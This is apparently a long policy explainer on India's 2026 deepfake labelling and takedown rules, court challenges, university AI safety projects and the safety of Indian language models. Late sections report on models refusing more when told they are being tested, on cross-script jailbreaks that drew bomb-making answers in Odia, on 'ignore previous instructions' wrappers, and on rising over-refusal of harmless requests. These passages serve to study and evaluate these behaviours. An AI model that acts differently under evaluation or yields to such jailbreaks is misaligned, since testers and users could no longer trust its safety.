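India's most detailed binding rules on AI cover realistic fake images, video and sound. Companies must block deceptive fakes, label other synthetic content, and remove unlawful material of any kind within three hours of a court order or government notice. MeitY (2026) published the rules in the official gazette on 10 February as an amendment to the Information Technology Rules of 2021. They took effect on 20 February, the last scheduled day of the AI Impact Summit.

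### What counts as synthetic

In Indian law, "synthetically generated information" means audio, images or video that someone has made or altered with a computer so that they seem real, and that show a person or event in a way viewers would probably mistake for the real thing.

The definition excludes an AI-written news story because it is text, and a cartoon of the prime minister because nobody would mistake it for him. It covers a face swap made by hand in an ordinary photo editor, because the definition does not depend on AI.

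MeitY made three exceptions:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning
- documents, presentations, teaching materials and research outputs, including hypothetical examples, as long as the result is not a false document or record
- changes made only to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original

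The day after publishing the rules, the government issued answers to common questions, which Outlook Money (2026) summarised. The government confirmed that people do not have to label AI-assisted teaching material or technical edits that do not misrepresent anything.

Dubbing is a harder case, and an important one in a country with so many languages. Suppose a minister speaks in Hindi and a broadcaster uses AI to produce a Tamil version in the minister's voice. Translation is exempt, but the broadcaster has generated an entire soundtrack that the minister never spoke, so a cautious broadcaster would label it.

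### Labels, metadata and declarations

Any intermediary whose service lets people make or share synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating or spreading unlawful material. MeitY's list includes child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, false documents, content about obtaining explosives or weapons, and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive.

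A company cannot make a deceptive deepfake lawful by labeling it. Labels are for lawful AI-made content, such as an advertisement with a lifelike AI presenter. The label must be easy to notice on video and images, and audio must begin with a spoken disclosure.

The company must also embed permanent metadata (information stored inside the file) or use another technical method to record where the file came from. This includes a unique identifier that points to the service that made the file. The duty to embed applies only "to the extent technically feasible". The company must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

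MeitY published a draft on 22 October 2025. The law firm JSA (2026) notes that the draft was mainly about labels and metadata, and that the ministry reworked its scope and enforcement for the final version. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reported that the ministry dropped a requirement that the label cover 10% of the visual area. The final version instead requires the label to be "prominent", which leaves room for sensible design but is harder for officials to check than a fixed percentage.

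Before publishing an upload, the largest social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer with automated tools or other technical means, and label the content if either the user or the check confirms that it is.

All these duties fall on intermediaries. MeitY evidently assumed that image generators are intermediaries, but this is legally uncertain, as it is for chatbots. If a court ruled that image generators were not intermediaries, the companies running them could escape the duty to label.

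### Deadlines and the liability shield

The gazette text confirms the much-reported cut from 36 hours to three. MeitY shortened the other deadlines too:

| What starts the clock | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or written government notice about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about sensitive content such as nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
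| Other urgent complaints | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

A platform that misses the deadline for a government notice can lose its immunity under Section 79 for that content. It can also lose immunity if it knowingly allowed, promoted or failed to act on synthetic content that broke the rules. Losing immunity exposes the platform to lawsuits or prosecution but is not itself a penalty.

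MeitY also clarified that removing content in compliance with the rules does not endanger a platform's immunity. If Meta wrongly removes a genuine video, it annoys a user, but if it wrongly leaves a fake online, it may face a court case, so a moderator who is still unsure with half an hour left will usually remove the video.

In mid-September, government sources argued that Meta should count as a "service provider" as well as an intermediary, because its algorithms determine who sees what. Mondaq's *Is Meta Still Just An Intermediary?* (2026) points out that Indian law has no separate "service provider" category.

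### One fake video, hour by hour

Imagine a fake video in which a state's finance minister announces that a local bank is about to stop withdrawals.

A man with a grudge against a bank might make a deepfake video that misrepresents a real person in a way likely to deceive. The operator of a commercial app should block him, but he could download an open model, which anyone can run, and use it on his own computer. No company could then stop him from making the video, and the file would have no label or metadata.

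If a user uploads an AI-generated video to Instagram and declares that it is not synthetic, and Meta's software finds nothing conclusive, the video goes up. Meta has probably not broken India's rules, since it only has to take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to verify what users declare.

By 11 a.m. customers are queuing outside the bank's branches. At 11.15 the minister's office complains to Instagram that someone is impersonating her, which gives Meta two hours to act, until 1.15 p.m. The police could also send a notice, but the officer must be at least a Deputy Inspector General and have specific authority to do so. If the notice goes out at 12.30, Meta has three hours to comply, until 3.30, so the minister's own complaint is the quicker route.

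Meta removes the video at 1 p.m., three hours after it appeared. Under the old rules it could have waited until 11.15 the next morning. The shorter deadline is an improvement for the bank, but the video had been doing damage for more than an hour before anyone complained.

Large platforms must use automated tools to find content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed, but only if they removed it under a court order or government notice. A police notice is therefore still useful after the original is gone. It may not help against a cropped or captioned copy, which is arguably no longer identical. Each platform's removal deadline starts when that platform receives a complaint or notice. A victim can also ask a platform for the uploader's identity, which it may disclose if the law allows.

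### Why labels miss the worst fakes

The man in the example did not have to bypass any safeguard. The labelling rules work mainly when companies comply and users are willing to disclose that their content is AI-made, so they are better suited to regulating advertising than to preventing fraud.

Metadata is also easy to lose. If someone films a screen with a second phone, the new file will contain none of the original's metadata. A watermark, a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, is harder to remove, but editing and compression can damage it.

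*India Wants Machines To Police Deepfakes*, a researcher's article in ABP Live, imagines a retired bank clerk in Patna who receives a clip of his grandson in a hospital bed, asking for money in Bhojpuri. The face and room are real, and only ten seconds of the audio are fake. A free detector he tries rates the clip "Real, 92%". The article cites tests in which open-source detectors performed roughly half as well on deepfakes circulating online as on laboratory data, and many were barely better than chance. The online test set was mostly English, so a Bhojpuri clip would be even less familiar to them.

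The same article describes an "implied truth" effect, in which people who are used to seeing labels on some synthetic content find unlabelled content more believable. Partial labelling could therefore help scammers.

Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many genuine uploads on a large platform. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads in a day, of which 10,000 are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag 9,000 synthetic uploads and 49,500 genuine ones, so about 85% of its warnings will be mistakes. If the platform labels every flagged upload, a politician filmed taking a bribe could use a mistaken label to claim that the video is fake. The platform can set the detector to flag fewer uploads, but it will then miss more fakes. Several Indian universities are working on better detectors.

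### Three hours for everything

Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute pointed out in Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* (2026) that the three-hour limit "applies to everything", not only synthetic media. He thought platforms could not realistically decide within two or three hours what is unlawful, and expected them to rely more on automation. Srinivas Kodali, an independent researcher, told the magazine that the government was less worried about any single article than about one "going viral".

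The speed at which content spreads is also the best argument for the deadline, as the run on the bank shows. Officials told Singh that 36 hours was too slow once content had spread. But the bank video is an easy case, because the minister knows whether she said those words. Satire or an accusation against the police is much harder to judge in a few hours, and the notice may come from the government that the post criticises.

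The government has two main ways to order content offline, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Section 69A of the Information Technology Act limits blocking to grounds such as national security and public order. It normally provides for a hearing before a committee, though the orders are confidential. The three-hour notices come under Section 79 and cover any unlawful act. The rules do not provide for a hearing or require anyone to tell the user. Many notices go through Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal.

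Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content and accounts in India for alleged violations of local law in the first half of 2026, up from about 41,400 in the previous six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). Government and court requests to Google rose less sharply, from 2,483 to 4,006.

None of these figures is a count of deepfakes, and neither company separates the three-hour notices from Section 69A orders. Besides the new deadline, possible causes of the rise include the student protests that began in Delhi in June and Meta's connection of its systems to Sahyog in 2025. Alt News (2026), a fact-checking site, cited an Indian Express report that Meta's systems can remove posts marked on the portal without separate human review. In early August, the opposition Aam Aadmi Party and the youth wing of the Congress party complained that Instagram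 was repeatedly removing their posts.

The Press Information Bureau replied on 20 August that an article about automated blocking and a surge in content blocks during the protests was misleading. According to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026), the bureau said the shorter deadline was meant to speed up action against unlawful content. It also said most of the material the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre had flagged over two years involved financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children.

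The centre sends only a small part of the notices. Alt News gives the bureau's total as 298,000 web addresses between March and July, of which the centre sent 51,000, or about a sixth. State governments sent 244,000, which the bureau's reply did not break down by subject.

Meta alone restricted about 18 times as many items in its six-month period as officials flagged on all platforms in their five-month period. This could be because one flagged address can lead to an account with many posts, or because matching software can turn one notice into many removals. Meta has not published enough detail to tell.

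There seem to be no figures on labelling. In August, officials held technical talks with Meta about deepfakes and unlabelled AI content and asked the company for specific measures and results, according to Telangana Today's *Govt holds technical talks with Meta over deepfakes, harmful AI content* (2026).

The rules on synthetic content appear to have stayed the same since February, except that MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected references to criminal statutes. Some August reports of new deadlines were describing the February amendment. Officials have issued advisories since then, including one on 2 November in which the information and broadcasting ministry told platforms to pay "particular attention" to the duties on synthetic content. Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) notes that this advisory created no new law.

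### The court challenges

The main cases so far are about takedowns, and the labelling duties have been litigated much less. The Punjab and Haryana High Court gave the clearest ruling on 5 October. A police superintendent had told Meta to disable a news company's Facebook page, and the company learned of it only from a notice on the page. The court overturned the block because the officer's rank was too low, and held that users must receive a copy of a takedown notice when the platform does.

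In a letter on 30 November, MeitY asked platforms to tell affected users which authority had sent a notice, when it arrived and what law it cited. The letter does not cover Section 69A orders. It also relies on platforms to inform users, though the simplest way to follow the court's reasoning would be for the official who sends a notice to give the user a copy.

Two petitions in the Delhi High Court challenge the requirement to find identical copies. The 2021 rules required large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools for this, but MeitY removed that word in February. The legal news site LiveLaw went to court after Instagram restricted three of its reels about Supreme Court proceedings, two of them within 15 minutes of upload, according to NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta* (2026). That speed suggests software made the decision.

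Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress brought the other petition. Meta had restricted posts that included a wedding invitation to the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi and birthday greetings. Asianet Newsable's *Manu Jain Challenges Automated Blocking Of Rahul Gandhi Social Posts* reported that Jain suspects Meta's systems use Gandhi's name and photograph as keywords. This is only an allegation, but exact matching could explain the removals only if someone had already ordered the same images taken down. Otherwise, Meta removed more than the rule requires.

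Meta's lawyer told the court on 3 December that Jain should have used the complaints process first, and that his dispute over the rule was with the government. The court will take up both petitions on 18 January 2027.

The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani have challenged Sahyog in the Bombay High Court. The judges adjourned their petitions indefinitely on 11 September, according to *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026).

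### Celebrities and their likenesses

Film stars won court orders against deepfakes before MeitY wrote these rules. India has no statute on personality rights, so judges have based them on privacy, trademark and copyright law. In *Anil Kapoor v Simply Life India* (2023), the Delhi High Court barred the defendants from using the actor's name, image and voice for commercial gain, including with AI. The court accepted that satire, parody and genuine criticism of famous people remain free speech.

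In *Arijit Singh v Codible Ventures* (2024), the Bombay High Court found, at an interim stage, that offering software that converts any voice into a celebrity's without the celebrity's permission violates their rights. The takedown rules don't cover such tools, so a cloning service can stay open even after a platform removes a cloned song.

These orders depend on commercial value and good lawyers. If a scammer used the imaginary cotton grower's face to sell fake pesticide, she would probably not get an injunction in time. The two-hour complaint would be far more useful to her, if she knew about it and the platform had someone who could read it in Marathi.

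## What do IIT Madras and other universities work on?

Indian universities that study AI safety mostly work on bias, privacy and detecting fakes. The most influential group is the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, in Chennai, because its head, Balaraman Ravindran, also chaired the committee that wrote the Governance Guidelines. The IndiaAI Mission's safety pillar funds 13 projects, most of them at other universities.

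### The centre at IIT Madras

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, inaugurated CeRAI on 27 April 2023, according to India Today NE's *IIT Madras launches the Centre for Responsible AI with Google's funding*. Google gave the centre a million dollars and became its first "platinum consortium member" (IIT Madras, 2023). The gift equals about two-fifths of what the government later set aside for the whole safety pillar over five years. Google would also have to obey any Indian AI law. There is no sign that the gift gave Google influence, but a country with one leading centre should want most of that centre's money to come from public funds.

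The centre is small. CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* describes it as "virtual", and its recent papers and launch notes name about a dozen researchers, including students and an intern. Even so, it wants to become India's standard body for recommending AI guidelines and policies.

Ravindran's appointments have brought it partway towards that. His Guidelines committee also included Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India and Amlan Mohanty, who had argued for a safety institute in 2024, according to SCC Online (2025). Ravindran now sits on MeitY's expert committee. He is also an alternate member of the national committee on AI standards, where R. Venkatesh Babu represents the Indian Institute of Science, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee*.

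In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Ravindran to its new scientific panel on AI, which will publish a yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* reports that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and will serve for three years in their personal capacity. Ravindran nevertheless told IIT Madras (2026) that he was honoured to be "representing India".

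Because Ravindran holds so many posts, research gets into policy quickly. In October 2025, he and Geetha Raju proposed a federated national database of AI incidents, in which separate bodies would keep their own records and share them, with a single portal for reports. A month later, his committee recommended a national incident database. The database is a good idea, but if Ravindran overlooks a risk, few of the people who could notice are independent of him.

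### Tools for Indian conditions

CeRAI's *IndiCASA* dataset contains about 2,500 sentences that express stereotypes, or their opposites, about caste, gender, religion, disability and socioeconomic status. The Guidelines barely covered this subject. Researchers took sentences from an earlier dataset, used language models to write variations, and had linguists and social scientists review all of them, according to IIT Madras (2025).

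*IndiCASA* (2025) tests language models for stereotypes by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of sentences. Ordinary embeddings would place "the sweeper's daughter became a sweeper" close to "the sweeper's daughter became a judge", because the sentences share most of their words. Contrastive training adjusts the numbers so that stereotypes are close to other stereotypes and far from their opposites. A tester can then have a model finish a sentence and measure whether the result is closer to the stereotypes or their opposites.

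This can catch a chatbot that repeats prejudices, but it is less likely to catch a recruitment tool that ranks applicants with certain surnames lower without ever writing a prejudiced sentence. To find that bias, a tester would have to submit the same CV many times under different names.

The centre's AI Evaluation Tool tests whole chatbots by simulating a user and scoring the replies for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and fairness. Version 0.2.0 has 48 metrics and just over 400 test cases in several Indian languages. If every metric had its own cases, each would have about eight, and a chatbot that failed one time in ten would pass all eight 43% of the time. Some cases can probably serve several metrics, but the tool would need many more cases before a ministry could certify a chatbot with it. At the launch, V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, asked how anyone would certify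 a chatbot for schools.

CeRAI also studies people whose work AI controls. For a report on the gig economy, its researchers interviewed workers who get their jobs through apps. Software assigned the work and managed performance, but workers believed a human was making the decisions. A delivery rider who wrongly thinks a manager penalised him may complain to someone who cannot reverse the penalty.

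### The case for small models

In the centre's newest policy proposal, *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) recommend using less AI. They want engineers to write down what a system has to do, ask whether it needs AI at all, and if so, pick the smallest model that can do the job with a verified safety margin. They reject both copying the expensive American and Chinese model programmes and simply adapting foreign products.

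For the imaginary cotton-farming chatbot, that might mean a small speech model connected to an official table of pesticide doses. It would be cheaper to run than a general model, and it could not help anyone write malware because it would lack the necessary knowledge. According to the white paper, narrower systems are often easier to interpret and govern, but an efficient system can still be unjust.

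Its discussion of scale is closer to the worries of the early summits. Large models sometimes seem to gain abilities suddenly as developers make them bigger, and researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real. Part of the effect may come from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer to a sum counts as correct only if all ten digits are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct sums goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, which would look like a sudden jump to someone who counted only complete sums.

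Other evidence suggests that some jumps are real. In experiments on "grokking", a tiny network trained on simple arithmetic first memorises the examples, then abruptly starts solving new ones after much more training. Ravindran and colleagues say that if large models behave this way, tests on smaller versions cannot always predict the risks of bigger ones. They conclude that developers should test, audit and monitor models at every step up in size, and that evaluation should get more funding.

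That is sound advice, but a frugal policy does not give India a way to follow it. The government can choose small models for its own services, but it does not control which models foreign companies train or criminals use against an Indian power grid.

### The 13 funded projects

The IndiaAI Mission chose its safety projects in two rounds. MeitY listed the first eight in December 2024, and the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) named the other five. TEC in the table is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecoms department's technical standards body.

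| Problem | Who does the work | Project | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data and methods to reduce bias in datasets and training | 1 |
| Bias | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in health-care systems | 1 |
| Bias | IIIT Delhi and TEC | Tools for assessing a model's fairness | 1 |
| Bias | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Measuring gender bias in language models for agriculture | 2 |
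| Privacy | IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning in generative models | 1 |
| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | Machine learning that protects personal data | 1 |
| Explainability | DIAT Pune, a defence institute, and Mindgraph Technology | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | 1 |
| Auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits | 1 |
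| Deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Saakshya, a system of several AI agents for detection | 2 |
| Deepfakes | IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic service | AI Vishleshak, for fake video, fake audio and forged signatures | 2 |
| Deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur | Detecting cloned voices in real time | 2 |
| Testing language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC | Track-LLM, for risk and transparency | 1 |
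| Testing language models | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, for penetration testing | 2 |

Several of these suit Indian needs well. Digital Futures Lab and Karya could measure whether the cotton-farming chatbot serves women as well as it serves men. The Kharagpur detector, if it works on phone-quality audio, might protect older people from scam calls that use cloned voices to ask for money.

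The projects' results are harder to establish. Both official lists give titles and institutions, but no budgets or deadlines. Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission* reports that Vaishnaw told parliament in July 2026 which subjects the 13 projects cover, but it mentions no results. If the Mission divided the pillar's entire budget equally among the projects, each would get about Rs 1.6 crore, or $190,000. That could pay for a few researchers for a few years, so modest results would be understandable.

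IndiaAI's second call invited proposals on watermarking, but the selection committee chose three deepfake detectors and no watermarking projects. MeitY published its draft labelling rules two weeks later, and a more durable watermark would have helped the people who had to comply with them.

### How to check that a model has forgotten

IIT Jodhpur's first project, on machine unlearning, shows why such projects take time. Suppose a hospital trains a language model on 100,000 discharge summaries, and one patient later withdraws her consent. The hospital can delete her file, but traces of her details may remain in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The only sure remedy is to train a new model on the other 99,999 summaries, which is too expensive to do for every request.

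Engineers therefore look for shortcuts. A common one is to run training in reverse on the patient's record, making the model worse at predicting it, while continuing ordinary training on the rest so that the model stays useful. They then need to know whether this worked as well as starting again, and they have several ways to check:

- They ask the model about the patient, directly and in roundabout ways.
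- They measure whether it still summarises other patients' records as well as before.
- They try a membership inference attack, guessing from the model's behaviour whether her record was in the training data.
- They briefly train the model on a few related records and see whether the forgotten details come back.

In the membership test, unlearning has worked if it lowers an attacker's success rate from 70% to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. If the rate falls to 30%, the engineers have gone too far, because the attacker can reverse every guess and be right 70% of the time. A model that does unusually badly on one patient's record also reveals that the record was in its training data.

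A model can stop stating information that it still stores. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) therefore assesses unlearning through a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity between the question and the answer. If a simple program can recover a patient's diagnosis from those patterns, the model has not unlearned it.

Researchers also use "unlearning" for two different tasks, and the title of *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls for using the word more carefully. One task is removing a single patient's influence from a model to protect privacy, and the other is removing a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of how to make a nerve agent. The second is harder because the ability may rest on thousands of harmless chemistry texts. In India, the second problem also arises with radiology models that could reveal the sex of a foetus. A developer might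 remove that ability, but anyone with a copy of the model and a few hundred labelled scans could try to restore it.

IIT Jodhpur's project title covers generative foundation models in general, so it fits both protecting privacy and controlling powerful models. Most projects on the list concern bias or forensics, and this is the privacy project most likely to help with control.

### Models that behave better during tests

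The most relevant recent Indian study for that purpose came from outside the 13 projects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models refuse more harmful requests when they are told that someone is testing them. The team, at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani, gave 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada to each of four open-weight models, one of them from the Indian company Sarvam.

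Before each request they put the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant.", and in four of the five versions they added a note. Another AI model, which did not see the note, then judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows the percentage-point change in refusals compared with no note, averaged over all models and languages.

| What the note told the model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
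|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation, scored by a red team | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information, as a machine-style configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The effect was larger in the Indian languages (14.4 points) than in English (10.6). A chatbot that refused 85% of harmful requests in a ministry's obvious safety test in Tamil might refuse closer to 70% from ordinary users. The models' refusals of harmless requests in Indian languages also rose, from 6.9% to 11.3%.

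A note about a safety evaluation may work as an instruction to be careful, which is a simpler explanation than a model trying to fool its testers. The experiment shows how models respond when told about a test, but doesn't measure how often they recognise one unaided. Garg and colleagues cite English-language work that points to smaller effects, including a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and had native speakers check only a small sample of the translated requests.

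Even so, the finding complicates India's plans. Officials want standards for testing models, and the Guidelines rely on human review of outputs, but both work less well if a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being checked. A sensible tester would use realistic requests and compare the results with records of real use, though only the company has those records.

### What the universities leave out

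Four of the 13 funded projects are about bias, three are about deepfakes, and four cover privacy, explainability and auditing. The other two test language models in general, and Anvil's penetration testing mostly means looking for ways to attack a system, not for what the system could do to others. No project title mentions loss of control, dangerous capabilities or AI agents that act on their own, although Ravindran's committee listed loss of control as a risk.

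Part of the reason is that Indian courts, police and banks need deepfake detectors now. Universities also cannot test an unreleased American model with its safeguards off unless the company agrees. A shortage of computing power, the third reason usually given, is a weaker explanation. By July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had allocated 9.3 million GPU hours to 237 projects, an average of about 39,000 each. Garg and colleagues collected 47,880 responses. Even if each response took a full minute on one GPU, the experiment would need about 800 hours, or 2% of the average allocation.

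Much safety research on open models is about that cheap. Universities could, without anyone's permission, study whether an agent obeys a command to stop halfway through a task, or whether one model reliably catches another breaking its rules. Some Indians work on such questions, often in student groups and fellowships outside the university system.

Mayank Vatsa's complaint that India has not produced a single AI safety benchmark is too harsh, since *IndiCASA* came out a year before he made it. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) adds Indian tests of safety and fairness to Inspect, the British institute's open testing software. Vatsa also told Ayush that none of the scientific models use independently developed Indian benchmarks. That criticism is more serious, because a university cannot make Sarvam or OpenAI run its benchmark and report the score.

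## How safe are India's own language models, and who tests them?

Nobody can say with much confidence how safe India's own language models are. Their developers have published very few safety results, and no state body appears to test models before release. Indian researchers have built tests, mostly for bias, that could help, but developers don't have to run them.

Officials call these models "sovereign" because Indian teams build them with state support, mainly for Indian languages. The IndiaAI Mission has selected 20 of them. The best documented come from the startup Sarvam AI and from BharatGen, which the Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen* describes as a government-funded project led by IIT Bombay.

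### What Sarvam and BharatGen have released

Sarvam launched its two main models at the summit on 18 February (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*). Sarvam says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both from scratch in India on the Mission's chips. Its earlier Sarvam-M was a version of a model from the French company Mistral. In March 2026 Sarvam put the new models online for anyone to download (Open Source For You, 2026, *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*).

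BharatGen started with a smaller model that works only in Hindi and English, described in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025). The model's successor covers all 22 languages listed in India's constitution and has a page, *Param2-17B-Thinking* (BharatGen, 2026), on AIKosh, the government's portal for datasets and models.

| Model | Parameters | Languages | Release terms | Safety work disclosed |
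|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | 30 and 105 billion | English and 22 Indian languages | Anyone may use, change or sell them | Training on risky requests; no scores |
| BharatGen Param-1 | 2.9 billion | English and Hindi | Download from AIKosh | Filtered training data and a toxicity test |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion | English and 22 Indian languages | Non-commercial use only | None on its AIKosh page |

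These models are already in use. Sarvam 30B handles phone conversations for businesses, and Sarvam 105B powers the company's chat assistant. BharatGen has adapted Param-1 for finance, law and farming, which makes the cotton grower's chatbot imagined in earlier sections more realistic. BharatGen has also worked with Maharashtra's government on a tool called MahaGPT, according to Voice&Data's *BharatGen launches 17B AI model in 22 Indian languages*.

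None of India's own language models is close to the frontier. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Sarvam reported 45.0% for its larger model and 66.6% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which Sarvam already counted as previous-generation. Someone who wanted help attacking a power grid would choose a stronger model. The likelier harms from Indian models are wrong advice on pesticide doses, prejudiced answers, and scam messages in fluent Tamil.

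### What the developers disclose

Sarvam describes its safety work in one paragraph. The company wrote a list of risks, some specific to India, and an internal specification of how its models should behave. It then used automated red-teaming to find requests that got past the models' safeguards, paired those requests with acceptable answers, and trained the models on the pairs.

That is a sensible method, but Sarvam has not said how well it worked. Its benchmark tables cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge and agent tasks, but include no safety tests. A copy of the smaller model's card on Hugging Face, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B*, has no safety section in its index either.

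Sarvam tested language quality thoroughly. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages and wrote each translation in both its native script and Latin letters, for 4,840 prompts in all. Google's Gemini 3 then compared Sarvam's answers with those of other models on fluency, correct use of language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won about 90% of the comparisons. Adding 50 dangerous requests in the same languages and scripts would have taken only 2,200 more prompts. The summit pledge on multilingual evaluation, which Sarvam and BharatGen both signed, does not require such prompts.

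BharatGen tried to make Param-1 safe mainly through its training data. Pundalik and colleagues removed offensive and casteist material from the examples that taught the model to follow instructions, along with anything politically or religiously sensitive in India. This should stop the model from copying insults, but it also removes examples of how to answer a hard question well. Someone who asks Param-1 whether Brahmins are superior to other castes needs a clear no, and the model may have seen few examples of one. Sarvam's approach of pairing bad requests with good answers seems better here.

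The team also used ToxiGen, a collection of more than 270,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. None of the groups is a caste, so a good score would be little evidence about caste prejudice, the kind that most worries Indian researchers.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 generated many of Param-1's training examples by turning Indian books and transcripts into questions and answers. Another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, graded them for relevance, fluency, helpfulness and how closely they followed the instruction, and the developers kept only those with perfect marks. A safety reviewer would want to check Param-1's answers about India's disputed border with China.

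BharatGen describes the chatbot version of Param-1 as a foundation for further "safety testing". That leaves the testing to whoever builds on it, possibly a small firm making a helpline for farmers.

### Why a refusal may not carry over

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples of them paired with good answers. Most of the examples are in English, and the developers hope the model will also refuse such requests in other languages.

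One obstacle is that models are trained on little text in Indian languages. Pundalik and colleagues put the share of Indian languages in the training data of Meta's Llama at 0.01%. A model with limited ability in Odia may fail to detect that a request is dangerous but still be able to answer it.

Models also read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By the same team's count, Llama uses an average of 1.35 tokens per English word, 2.65 per Hindi word and 15.9 per Odia word. Sarvam-M uses 17.2 per Odia word, though Sarvam says its newer models are far more efficient. Splitting a word into that many pieces makes it harder for a model to connect it with the dangerous English word it learned to refuse.

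People in India also type Hindi in Latin letters and switch to English mid-sentence. BharatGen sorted Param-1's main training text by language, partly to keep out such mixtures, and later added some mixed-language speech.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), who work for Oracle in the United States, tested 12 models with 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages for their paper *IndicJR*. In one example of why script matters, several models gave unsafe answers to a request for bomb-making instructions in Odia script but often refused the same words in Latin letters. Manipulative instructions in English also worked when the researchers attached them to requests in Indian languages.

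Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's headline figure, a success rate of nearly 100% for attacks on models that could answer freely, overstates the danger. They counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse. But most of the prompts were harmless tasks built from Wikipedia passages, wrapped in phrases like "ignore previous instructions", and a model that simply did such a task was arguably right.

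Garg and colleagues cite research showing that a common safeguard, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, works less well in some languages than in others. A ministry would need to test this method in Tamil and Bengali before relying on it in those languages.

Some developers add a separate guard model that screens requests and answers. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes one for Indian languages. Its developers also tested it on six languages missing from its training data, including Dogri and Konkani. They reported that it never blocked a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer program. That result is useful, but a guard that blocked nothing would score the same on this test.

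### One question in 12 languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) ran the broadest study of refusals, *IndicSafe*. They wrote 500 English prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, including 125 harmless ones. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 languages, and the researchers gave all 6,000 translations to ten models. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

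GPT-4o labelled 1% of the answers from xAI's Grok-3 as unsafe, 2.6% from Claude Sonnet 4, 20.7% from GPT-4o Mini and 49.5% from the small, older Qwen 1.5. The test included no Indian models. An Indian company's choice of which model to build on may matter more than any safety work it does afterwards.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri instead emphasise that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. They conclude that changing the language changes the judgement in nearly 90% of cases, but this is misleading because a single differing label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time.

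The labels probably also exaggerate the differences, because they separate a bare refusal from an answer that explains why the request is wrong. In the published examples, GPT-4o marked one model's condemnation of arson as "safe" and another reply, which declined to teach shoplifting, as a "refusal". A model that gave one kind of reply in Hindi and the other in Odia would count as inconsistent, even though neither reply would help anyone do harm.

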